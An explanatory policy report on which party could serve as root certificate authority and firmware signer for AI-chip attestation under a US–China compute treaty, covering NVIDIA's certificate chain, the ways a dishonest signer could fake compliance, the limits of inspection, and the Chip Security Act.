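# Who should be the root certificate authority for AI chips under an international treaty

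## What does a root certificate authority do when an AI chip reports on itself?

A root certificate authority, or root signer, is an organisation whose signing key other people trust without further proof. It signs statements about which cryptographic key belongs to whom, so anyone who trusts the root signer can trust those keys too. Web browsers rely on root signers to tell a bank's site from a copy of it. Makers of AI chips run their own root signers, mainly so that customers who rent a chip in another company's data centre can check that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The chip can supply an attestation report, which is a statement of its identity, firmware and settings, signed with a key inside the chip.

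An AI treaty could use the same system for a different purpose. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the computing power either may use to train one model, and they rely on the chips to report compliance. A chip in the inspected state would sign a compliance verdict, a statement on whether its workload kept to the treaty's rules. The verifying state, the treaty partner doing the checking, would receive only a small file. No inspector would be present at the chip, and the people who run the data centre would want the file to show compliance whatever the chip was doing.

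So the verifying state needs reason to believe that a real chip signed the file, that the chip was running software that computes verdicts correctly, and that nobody else has the key. At present, the state has to rely on the chipmaker's word for all three.

No NVIDIA GPU produces compliance verdicts today. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference list of what its verification tools output, covers the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the firmware matches fingerprints that NVIDIA has published. It does not cover the workload. A treaty would need new firmware, or a new program for the existing report to cover, but the signature on a verdict would presumably be verified through the same chain of keys.

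### Keys, signatures and certificates

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature on a file, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches that exact file. If even one character of the file changes, the check fails. (In practice the owner signs a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the file.) A successful check shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the file, but not who that holder is, and an impostor can make a new key pair in a fraction of a second.

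A certificate is a small signed file in which an authority states that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. Checking the authority's signature requires the authority's own public key, which needs its own certificate, so the certificates form a chain. The chain ends at the root certificate, which the root certificate authority signs with its own key. A self-signed certificate proves nothing by itself, since anyone can make one with any name on it. A verifier accepts the root certificate only because, before the exchange began, it had a copy from a source it trusted.

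A chip's certificate chain leads down to its device key, a unique private key that ideally never leaves the chip. The device certificate is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain type.

### The five certificates of an NVIDIA GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain in detail for the H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA describes its security design only in outline and keeps most of the code closed, so the researchers, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, extracted the certificates by intercepting calls in the GPU driver and in NVIDIA's open-source verification tools. The chain has five certificates, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists any other number as an error.

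| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation certificate | The GPU | The chip's own device key |
| Device identity certificate | The GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner authority |
| Provisioner certificate | The driver | NVIDIA's authority for the chip model |
| Model certificate | The driver | NVIDIA's root signer |
| Root certificate | The driver, though the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root signer |

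NVIDIA burns the device key into fuses when it manufactures the chip. When the GPU boots, it derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements (hashes) of the firmware it has loaded. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. This ties each report to the firmware, because different firmware yields a different attestation key.

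Three of the certificates come from the driver, which runs on the computer that houses the GPU. Under a treaty, that computer belongs to the inspected state. The provisioner and model certificates can safely come from it, because altering either one would invalidate the signature made by the authority above it. But a compromised driver could send a forged chain that includes a forged root, and every signature in it would check out. NVIDIA's verifier therefore discards the root it receives and uses a copy stored with the verification software.

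The verifier then checks the certificates from the device identity certificate up to the root, and checks with an NVIDIA server that each one is still valid. It fetches the attestation report only if the chain passes, then checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these with reference values, the published fingerprints of approved firmware, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

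Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors does the signing. An NVIDIA conference talk names the Foundation Security Processor, while NVIDIA's patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter because both processors are inside the boundary that users of the system already trust. That seems right for a cloud customer. But a rival government has not agreed to trust that boundary, and it would probably want to know which circuit holds the key before relying on its signatures.

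Their study covers only the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same arrangement on the newer Blackwell B200, with reports that chain to the manufacturer's root. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security as given. In the setup they describe, a remote verifier checks the GPU's report together with a signed "quote" from the Intel processor that hosts the GPU. This complicates any treaty, because a full check of one machine can involve two chipmakers.

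### Who signs between the root and the chip

The root signer certifies a few intermediate signers, which sign the chips' certificates. The root could sign every chip's certificate itself, but using its key thousands of times a day would make the key easier to steal. Microsoft's *X.509 certificate attestation*, a guide for makers of connected devices, suggests one intermediate per product line, company division or factory.

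NVIDIA uses factory-level signers for at least some products. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the certificate layers for the switch tray, which connects the GPUs in its rack-scale AI systems. The tray contains a TPM, a small standard security chip that holds keys. The top layer is the NVIDIA Identity Root CA. The second is an intermediate CA for TPM identities, which NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters. The third is a provisioning-facility intermediate, which "directly certifies" the devices, and each manufacturing facility has several of these. The bottom layer is the key in the TPM that signs reports.

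That page describes the TPM, not the GPU. The GPU arrangement is probably similar, because the H100's provisioner certificate also sits immediately above the device. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, a download page for a different switch tray, also fits the pattern. It lists one root, one second-layer certificate and four third-layer certificates whose names end in 01, 02, 10 and 17, but does not specify whether the numbers stand for factories.

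These layers matter to a rival government because a certificate chain is equally valid whichever intermediate it runs through. A government that trusts the root is therefore trusting every signer under it, including any that serves a production line in a third country.

Could a government simply install its own certificate next to NVIDIA's? That depends on the part. Many NVIDIA boards carry an external root of trust, a separate chip that checks another component's firmware and signs reports about it. On these, NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) is blunt: "Alternative, non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported." NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the components that have such a chip on the switch tray of its GB200 system:

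- the management controller, which administrators use to run the tray remotely
- the FPGA, a programmable logic chip
- the boot firmware of the tray's processor
- the NVSwitch chips, which carry traffic between GPUs

This list does not include GPUs, so the statement does not settle what an H100 or a B200 would accept. H100 boards can also carry an external root of trust. According to an NVIDIA engineer's developer forum post, cited by Gu and colleagues, it comes at the start of the GPU's boot sequence "if present". But NVIDIA's cloud verification service returns an error for any GPU certificate chain from outside NVIDIA's own system.

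Other NVIDIA products are more open. The BlueField-3, a network processor for data centres, keeps NVIDIA's chain in slot 0 of its certificate storage and lets customers load their own chains into other slots, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for a network card. The exclusion on the external roots of trust therefore looks like a product decision rather than a technical limit.

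### Four jobs in one company

As the chipmaker, NVIDIA does four jobs that people tend to treat as one role, "the root of trust," and a treaty could assign them to different parties.

The root certificate authority certifies devices through the chain above. It also holds the firmware signing key, which controls what low-level software a chip will run. On the H100, the driver passes firmware images to the Foundation Security Processor, which checks NVIDIA's signature before the code can start. The images usually ship with driver updates, so NVIDIA has to sign new firmware throughout the chip's life. For compliance verdicts, signing firmware may well matter more than certifying devices, since the firmware would compute the verdict that the certified key then signs.

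NVIDIA also publishes the reference values. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses terms from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, to describe NVIDIA's two roles for its networking products. NVIDIA is both the "Endorser", which backs the device's identity, and the "Reference Value Provider". The reference values have their own certificates, and for networking products NVIDIA gives them a root separate from the device root. This limits the damage if one key leaks, but NVIDIA still owns both roots.

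The hashes in NVIDIA's reference values let an outsider confirm that a device runs a firmware version NVIDIA approved, but they don't reveal what that firmware does. In April 2025, a contributor to an IETF wiki examined the reference file for one firmware version of the ConnectX-7, an NVIDIA network card. The file contained five measurements. Four were bare hashes, and the other was a configuration number that NVIDIA had not documented for that card, so the contributor had to interpret it using the BlueField-3 documentation. The certificate behind the file's signature is valid for fifteen years, until the end of 2039.

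A certificate can also be revoked after it is issued. NVIDIA runs a status service that, according to its *API Documentation*, returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The sample response there is dated 11 September 2024 and sets the next update for the following day, so a verifier that wants a current answer has to check with NVIDIA about once a day. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* page, the service covers both the device certificates and the certificates behind the reference values. If a GPU's certificate has been revoked, the troubleshooting guide recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. For a treaty, this means the chipmaker can disqualify a chip as well as vouch for one.

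The owner of these services also sets the terms for using them. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 they would require a key from an NVIDIA account and would rate-limit requests without one. Under those terms, a foreign ministry that wanted to check verdicts at scale would first have to register for an NVIDIA account.

NVIDIA also runs a cloud service that does the checking: it compares a GPU's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed result. The service collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity. When customers ask Intel's own product, Intel Trust Authority, to attest a GPU alone, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies NVIDIA's findings into its own signed answer. A verifying state doesn't need either service, because it can write its own verifier, and NVIDIA says it supports custom verifiers for its networking products. The state would still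 depend on NVIDIA for reference values and answers about revocation. Even the verifier that Gu and colleagues studied, which runs on the same machine as the GPU, fetches both over the network.

### One verdict, from chip to verifier

Suppose a data centre in the inspected state has finished a training run on a chip built like the H100, with firmware that can check whether workloads comply with the treaty. The verifying state requests the result of that check, and has to trust the chipmaker at five points in the process.

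1. The verifying state sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip includes the nonce in what it signs, so the data centre cannot resend last month's verdict. So far the state is relying on its own random numbers.

2. The chip has booted firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. That signature shows where the firmware came from. The verifying state has to believe that NVIDIA wrote it to judge workloads correctly and has signed no other version that would judge them differently.

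3. The firmware writes the verdict, and the chip signs it with the attestation key. Here the state has to believe that the secret in the fuses exists nowhere else, in particular that neither NVIDIA nor the factory kept a copy when the chip received it. It also has to believe that the hardware can keep a secret from its owner. The threat model for NVIDIA's system, as Gu and colleagues set it out, excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the circuits. That is reasonable for a cloud company guarding its customers' data. It is less so for a government with a laboratory and a motive.

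4. The verdict travels to the verifying state with its certificates, over networks that the inspected state controls. No trust is necessary here. Anyone on the route can hold the file back, but an altered file fails the signature check.

5. The verifying state discards the root certificate that came with the file, takes its own copy, and checks every signature on the chain. The arithmetic needs no trust either. What the arithmetic establishes is that NVIDIA's signers certified this key, and the state has to believe that they certify only keys inside genuine chips, because a certificate for a key on an ordinary laptop would pass the same check.

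6. It requests the status of each certificate, and NVIDIA's server returns "good". The state has to believe that NVIDIA would have reported a leaked key, and reported it promptly, even if the leak embarrassed the company or suited its government.

7. It compares the firmware measurements with the reference values, and they match. The state now knows that the chip ran the firmware on NVIDIA's list. It has to believe that the fingerprint on the list belongs to the program that NVIDIA described to the treaty's negotiators.

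If all five beliefs are true, the verdict holds. Some of them are easier to replace with independent checks than others. If NVIDIA let the verifying state read the source code and rebuild the published firmware image, the state could test the image itself, and the match in step 7 would be meaningful without NVIDIA's word. But reading code can't show whether someone at the factory copied a secret.

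The same applies to chip makers other than NVIDIA. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes a data centre with devices from several vendors, "each with their own distinct PKI", meaning each has its own root key and its own system for issuing certificates. AMD and Intel run their own roots for their processors, and Chinese makers of AI chips presumably do the same. A treaty covering American and Chinese chips would therefore start with several roots, and each country would find at least one of them controlled by a company that answers to the other.

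## What could a dishonest root signer fake?

What a dishonest party could fake depends on which of the chipmaker's jobs it does. A party that certifies keys can certify keys for chips that do not exist. A party that signs firmware can make a genuine chip report false information, and if it also publishes the reference values, it can add that firmware to the approved list. The operator of the status service can report a good chip as bad. A government that distrusts NVIDIA has to worry about all of these, because NVIDIA does all four jobs.

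### Chips that exist only on paper

A dishonest root signer can issue a valid certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. Suppose the signer certifies a key that an engineer generated on an ordinary laptop. The laptop can sign the verifying state's nonce, so the reply is fresh, and report the published reference values as its firmware measurements. It can then sign a verdict that a workload followed the treaty's rules, even though no workload ran. When the verifying state checks the reply, every signature in the chain is valid and every hash matches.

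The signer could also certify a key in an altered chip, such as one that lets its owner read out the key. This costs more than using a laptop, but there would be a chip to show an inspector who asked to see it.

A dishonest signer could also forge certificates to support a false accusation. It could certify a laptop's key under the serial number of a chip that a rival has declared, then use that key to sign a verdict that admits a violation. The accused state could respond by producing the real chip, whose certificate names a different key, and the two certificates for one serial number would point to the signer. A report from a chip that the state never declared would be harder to answer, because the state can't produce a chip that doesn't exist. But the accuser would have to explain how it knew where the chip was, since NVIDIA's current reports don't include a location.

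### Genuine chips that lie

Secure boot checks firmware signatures when the chip starts up, which protects the chip against everyone except the manufacturer. The manufacturer could sign firmware that stops counting operations when a certain kind of job arrives. The device key and certificate would still be genuine, but the verdict would be false.

Companies have cheated in a similar way before. At Volkswagen, dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Checking the cars' serial numbers would not have exposed this, because the cars were genuine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites the case in proposing that AI chips carry a small, auditable processor to check compliance.

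Reference values are the main defence against this, but they are weak if the party that signs the firmware also publishes the list, because it can add the malicious version. An independent publisher would help, but would not fully solve the problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that firmware takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version might hide its own alterations and report the hash of a clean one. They think comparing hashes would still catch cruder tampering. To catch subtler tampering, inspectors may have to take sample chips apart layer by layer and scan the memory that holds the first piece of firmware. Chip companies already take chips apart like this for failure analysis and intellectual property disputes.

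Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states create the list of reference values jointly, by running a compliant start-up together on hardware that protects each side's secrets and recording the resulting hashes. This is sensible, but both states would then have to trust that hardware.

In some ways the firmware key is more dangerous than the root. A dishonest certificate signer creates one false chip per certificate, while one signed firmware update can change the behaviour of every chip of a model. Whoever controls the firmware key can issue that update years after inspectors have left the factory, and a physical count would not detect it because all the chips are present and genuine.

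### Good chips declared bad

The status service can give false answers in both directions. If it returns "good" for a key that the chipmaker knows has leaked, verifiers will keep accepting reports signed with the stolen key. If it returns "revoked" for a sound chip, the chip keeps working but the verifying state stops accepting its reports. A state with a large declared fleet could suddenly be unable to prove compliance.

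False revocation would be more useful for pressure than for deception, because the victim would notice at once. The pressure would be greater if a treaty made a chip's operation depend on valid credentials. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes a design in which a co-processor on the chip holds a signed licence that an authority periodically renews. If the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. The survey also describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1% of its computing performance. With licences like these, the authority could slow or stop chips by refusing to sign.

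Even a country that bought its chips before any such scheme existed may not be safe. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that requires regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A firmware signer could then add this off switch to chips that a rival already owns, if the rival installs the update. The rival can refuse, but a treaty that requires up-to-date firmware would make refusal a violation.

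Petrie and Aarne also worry about quieter sabotage, in which a backdoor introduces unpredictable errors that slow a rival's AI development. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

### What a signer cannot do

Some fears about a foreign root are misplaced. If a chip generates its own device key and never releases the private half, the signer sees only the public half and cannot work out the private half from it, so it cannot sign a verdict with that chip's key. To fake a verdict, the signer has to certify another key, and the extra certificate is evidence against it if anyone finds it. This protection covers only keys that the chip generates, not secrets that the factory writes into its fuses.

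Owning the root does not let a company read workloads either, because a signing key can't decrypt data. There are two indirect routes, but both require more than the root. A signer that also controlled the network could pose as a certified chip and trick a customer into sending it data. A firmware signer could write code that copies data as the chip processes it. A state that runs its chips in its own building, cut off from outside networks, can block the first route and make the second much harder to exploit.

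### Whose chips, in whose data centre

A signer's motive depends on which government it answers to. In the table below, a chip's origin is the country of the company that signs its certificates and firmware, whatever country the factory is in. (TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the AI chips that NVIDIA designs.)

| | Inspected state: United States | Inspected state: China |
|---|---|---|
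| **American chips** | The United States gains by faking its own compliance. China fears false compliance. | The United States gains by faking a Chinese violation or cutting off chips. China fears false accusation and chips that stop working. |
| **Chinese chips** | China gains by faking an American violation or cutting off chips. The United States fears false accusation and chips that stop working. | China gains by faking its own compliance. The United States fears false compliance. |

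When a state runs foreign chips, the signer has little reason to help it cheat. Without NVIDIA's help, China could fake compliance on American chips only by stealing keys, recruiting someone at the factory or attacking the chips themselves. So NVIDIA's root gives the United States fairly good evidence about American chips in China, but it gives China very little evidence about American chips in the United States.

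When a state runs home-made chips, any legal power it has to compel the signer also extends to all the parties that could expose a forgery, namely the chip's designer, the data centre and the AI company. Baker and colleagues plan for designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all colluding against the verifying state in a coordinated government effort. They note that this rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which rely on trusting at least one of those parties. Security researchers often assume a dishonest manufacturer, but less often a dishonest designer.

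Forged proof of compliance is the main danger for two reasons. First, it is the only one of the three harms that the victim may never discover, because a government knows when a rival has accused it falsely or when its chips have stopped. Second, the deceived government goes on restraining itself while its rival does what the treaty forbids.

The other reason is that AI companies usually use domestic chips. American companies rely on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. China relies only partly on its own chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Chinese AI firms as using weakened American chips that complied with export controls, and probably also rented computing and smuggled chips. Ansari reports sustained Chinese investment in domestic chipmaking, but experts are divided on the results. One source in Ansari's survey describes Chinese manufacturing as "generations behind"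 in important segments, while another describes domestic chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. As Chinese companies replace American chips, American worries about false compliance will grow, and Chinese worries about an American off switch will shrink.

### A thousand keys with no chips

Suppose a state's own chipmaker builds 100,000 AI chips and the state declares all of them under the treaty. The state sends 99,000 to the declared data centres and 1,000 to a secret site. One factory intermediate then certifies 1,000 keys that exist only in software. A server in a declared data centre holds these keys and uses them to answer in place of the missing chips.

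The hidden chips don't need certificates, because nobody will request reports from them. The factory's records therefore show 100,000 chips built and 100,000 certificates issued.

Each month the verifying state sends out 100,000 nonces and receives 100,000 compliant verdicts. The signatures are valid up to the root. The status service returns "good" for every certificate, which is correct in the sense that the intermediate did issue them all. The measurements match the reference values because the server copied those values.

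More sophisticated remote checks don't help much. Ansari covers a proposal to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers, since signals cannot travel faster than light. A server in the declared building would pass this test even if the chips were elsewhere. The verifying state could also demand a heavy calculation within a time limit. A laptop standing in for the chips would fail, but the cheating state could pass the problem to the hidden chips. Measuring the data centre's electricity use would reveal a shortfall of about 1%, which a dishonest operator could make up with heaters. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms.

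According to figures in Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips in 56 days. If 1,000 hidden chips were as fast and worked together as well, they could do the same in about 115 days. Meta used 16,000 of the faster H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model, so 1,000 H100s would take sixteen times as long to do the same. Whether the fraud matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit, and a state that needed more chips could certify 10,000 keys as easily as 1,000.

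Only physical evidence will expose it. Inspectors could count the chips in the racks and find 99,000. They could also draw identities at random from the list of certified keys, ask to see each chip, and have it sign a new nonce while they watch. A sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one phantom. An inspector who instead picks chips from the racks and checks their certificates will never find a phantom, because phantoms aren't in the racks.

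Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating state to account for missing chips by reporting a small number of devices as "lost" or otherwise unavailable. Such claims would be plausible because hardware does fail. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. A treaty would probably have to require the state to keep its failed chips and hand them over on request.

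### Replacing only the root

Governments could not have prevented the fraud above just by putting a neutral root at the top of the chain. The root's operator would have certified the chipmaker's factory intermediate, which is a real organisation at a real factory, and the intermediate would have issued the same 1,000 false certificates. The operator would have signed nothing untrue, but every false verdict would have carried the root's authority. The operator can limit which intermediates exist and withdraw an intermediate's certificate after someone discovers a fraud, but it can't see what an intermediate signs unless the treaty gives it access to the factory.

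A neutral root would have even less effect on firmware. It would change who certifies the device key, but the chip would still run code signed by the chipmaker. All 100,000 chips could be genuine, with certificates from an honest root, and still run firmware that misreports.

Governments could transfer the firmware key as well. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's authority to approve software and give it to a chosen verifier. But some start-up code is permanently part of the chip, so a backdoor in it would survive the transfer. A verifying state that signed the firmware in its rival's chips could also use that power to spy on the rival, invent violations or shut the chips down. Petrie and Aarne would instead have the chip accept an update only when a set number of parties have approved it, so that no single party controls the firmware.

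Dividing the jobs would fit the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which lists endorsing devices and providing reference values as separate roles. An honest publisher of reference values can catch a dishonest firmware signer, at least if that signer is careless. Neither an honest firmware signer nor an honest status service can catch a dishonest certificate signer, because a phantom chip never runs the firmware and its certificate is in good standing.

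### Attackers who go after the chip

Even if every signer is honest, an owner may attack the chip to get its key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial secure hardware, so a sound root does not guarantee that every certified key is still secret.

Ansari sorts the possible attackers into three tiers, instead of asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof":

- Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting. They mostly attack the logic of the system, for example by exploiting weak firmware checks or disguising their workloads. Ansari thinks that current techniques can in principle deal with them.
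- Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can mount physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment that is commercially available.
- Nation-states have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. But each chip takes individual work, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. The more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would spread through a whole production run.

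These tiers are one researcher's judgement from the literature, and nobody has tested them against a chip built for treaty use. But the point about scale seems sound. If each chip has its own key, an owner who wants 1,000 stolen identities has to open 1,000 chips, while the dishonest intermediate in the example only has to run its signing software 1,000 times. A government that controls the signer would be wasting effort if it attacked the hardware.

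Ansari concludes that chips do not have to withstand every attack. For the two lower tiers, cheating should cost more than complying. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later by examining chips, cutting samples open or spotting inconsistencies in a registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on inspections to detect diversion of nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough if a treaty uses chips only for verification. If a treaty relied on chips to enforce the rules, a state could openly break its commitments and disable the checks, so the chip would need to shut itself down when it detected tampering.

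There is a strong case for using tamper evidence to deter a chip's owner from cheating. It is much easier to engineer than tamper-proofing, and a state that wants to look compliant has good reason to fear discovery. But it depends on inspectors being allowed to look and on seals that work, and Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be beaten. It also does nothing about a dishonest designer, because a backdoor that was in the design from the start leaves no sign of tampering, and the chip looks identical to every other chip from the same line. Baker and colleagues argue that to find the backdoor, the verifying state would have to check that the finished chip matches the design it was shown and that the design contains no backdoor.

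## Would the United States or China accept the other's chipmaker as root signer?

The United States and China would probably not accept each other's chipmakers as root signer at present, at least for an agreement that either side could gain much by breaking. Chinese companies have run American AI chips for years, and some still want more of them. But a buyer mostly risks its own data and uptime, whereas a state that relies on the chips' reports to verify a treaty risks being misled about what its rival is doing. Nearly all the public evidence about trust between the two countries concerns buying chips, so it applies only indirectly to a treaty.

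### Chinese distrust of NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened AI chip designed to comply with US export controls. The US government had just let sales of the chip resume after banning them in April. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It demanded documents but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

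NVIDIA replied that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control (Taipei Times, 2025), and added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told Bloomberg that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking. NVIDIA was talking about chips it had already sold and Kratsios about future ones, so both could be right. But Kratsios had given Chinese officials a new reason to worry, and they could not easily check NVIDIA's denial because most of its firmware is closed.

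Sales since then have been small compared with what Washington allowed. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped by then. This was partly because Beijing first resisted H200 imports and then let a few technology companies buy capped quantities, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). That article also cites a projection by TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, with Chinese suppliers,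 led by Huawei and Cambricon, taking nearly 80%.

It is unclear how much of this is distrust, because Beijing wants its own chip industry to grow and would have reason to cap H200 purchases even if it believed everything NVIDIA said. The approvals for Tencent and Alibaba suggest that Chinese companies were less worried than their regulator. The H20 summons is better evidence of suspicion than the sales figures, though it too may have been partly a bargaining move.

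If NVIDIA's falling market share leaves few American chips in China, its root would mostly certify chips in American data centres under a treaty. Beijing would trust NVIDIA's signature least on those chips.

### American distrust of Chinese hardware

Washington has not had to decide whether to trust attestation reports from Chinese AI chips, because American companies hardly use those chips. Its record on other Chinese hardware suggests it would be reluctant to. A 2018 defence law bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new equipment from both companies for sale in the United States. From December 2027 another law will bar agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC, which reportedly makes Huawei's AI processors.

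Some American restrictions have little to do with fear of backdoors. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without permission. The defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese chips made on silicon carbide, a material for power electronics. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) presents this ban as a response to Chinese subsidies. Still, the US government won't use Huawei's equipment in its own offices, so it is unlikely to trust Huawei to confirm that China is keeping to an AI treaty.

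The trade rules would also make Huawei's firmware harder to check. Since 2019, Huawei has been on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. American engineers reviewing the firmware in depth might need export licences to discuss technical details with the people who wrote it.

### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals that China's regulator complained about are close to becoming law. On 15 May 2025, about eleven weeks before the H20 summons, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga and seven co-sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) to stop chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and its chairman said he wanted confidence that exported chips "don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

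Supporters then moved to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In *Business Standard*, Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed on 3 December 2026. The package also includes two related bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. The final version had not yet come out, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed very little in the negotiations.

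A version that Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how the scheme would work. Commerce would have to make sure that every advanced data-centre AI chip sent abroad, or moved within a foreign country, has a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under a US arms embargo. China is one. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms:

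- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company with headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence

The requirements would arrive in stages.

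| Time after the Act becomes law | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and make the mechanisms compulsory |
| Two years, then once a year for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses |

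If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be compulsory by December 2027. The original bill allowed 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who wants faster action and says she has no legal training. The March text she quotes would also have required Commerce to include a duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, while the June version only allows this.

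Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips to supply the information. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later. It would help the American side, which would know roughly how many of its chips were in each country. The Act does not apply to chips in the United States, and China would get no such record of them.

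Commerce would probably rely heavily on information from companies and from the chips themselves, because it would have too few staff to count chips around the world. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that the extra work would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

### What the Act would do to a US root

The Act is milder than its critics in Beijing might assume, because it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or any change to the hardware. But the clause that says so also leaves Commerce's other powers intact, so Commerce could still require such measures under a different law. For the second stage, Commerce would also have to assess methods that prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, which is a wider aim than finding them.

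The larger problem is that the certificate chain behind a treaty verdict would also support American export enforcement. In a location check, a server sends a chip a signal and needs to know that the reply came from that particular chip, so the chip would presumably sign the reply with a key that NVIDIA had certified. NVIDIA's firmware would have to run the check, and NVIDIA or its customers would pass the results to the US government. Under a treaty, China would be relying on the same company and the same certificate chain for neutral evidence of American compliance.

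NVIDIA has already taken on part of this work without waiting for the Act. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where, so that Commerce can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Two weeks earlier, the US government began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

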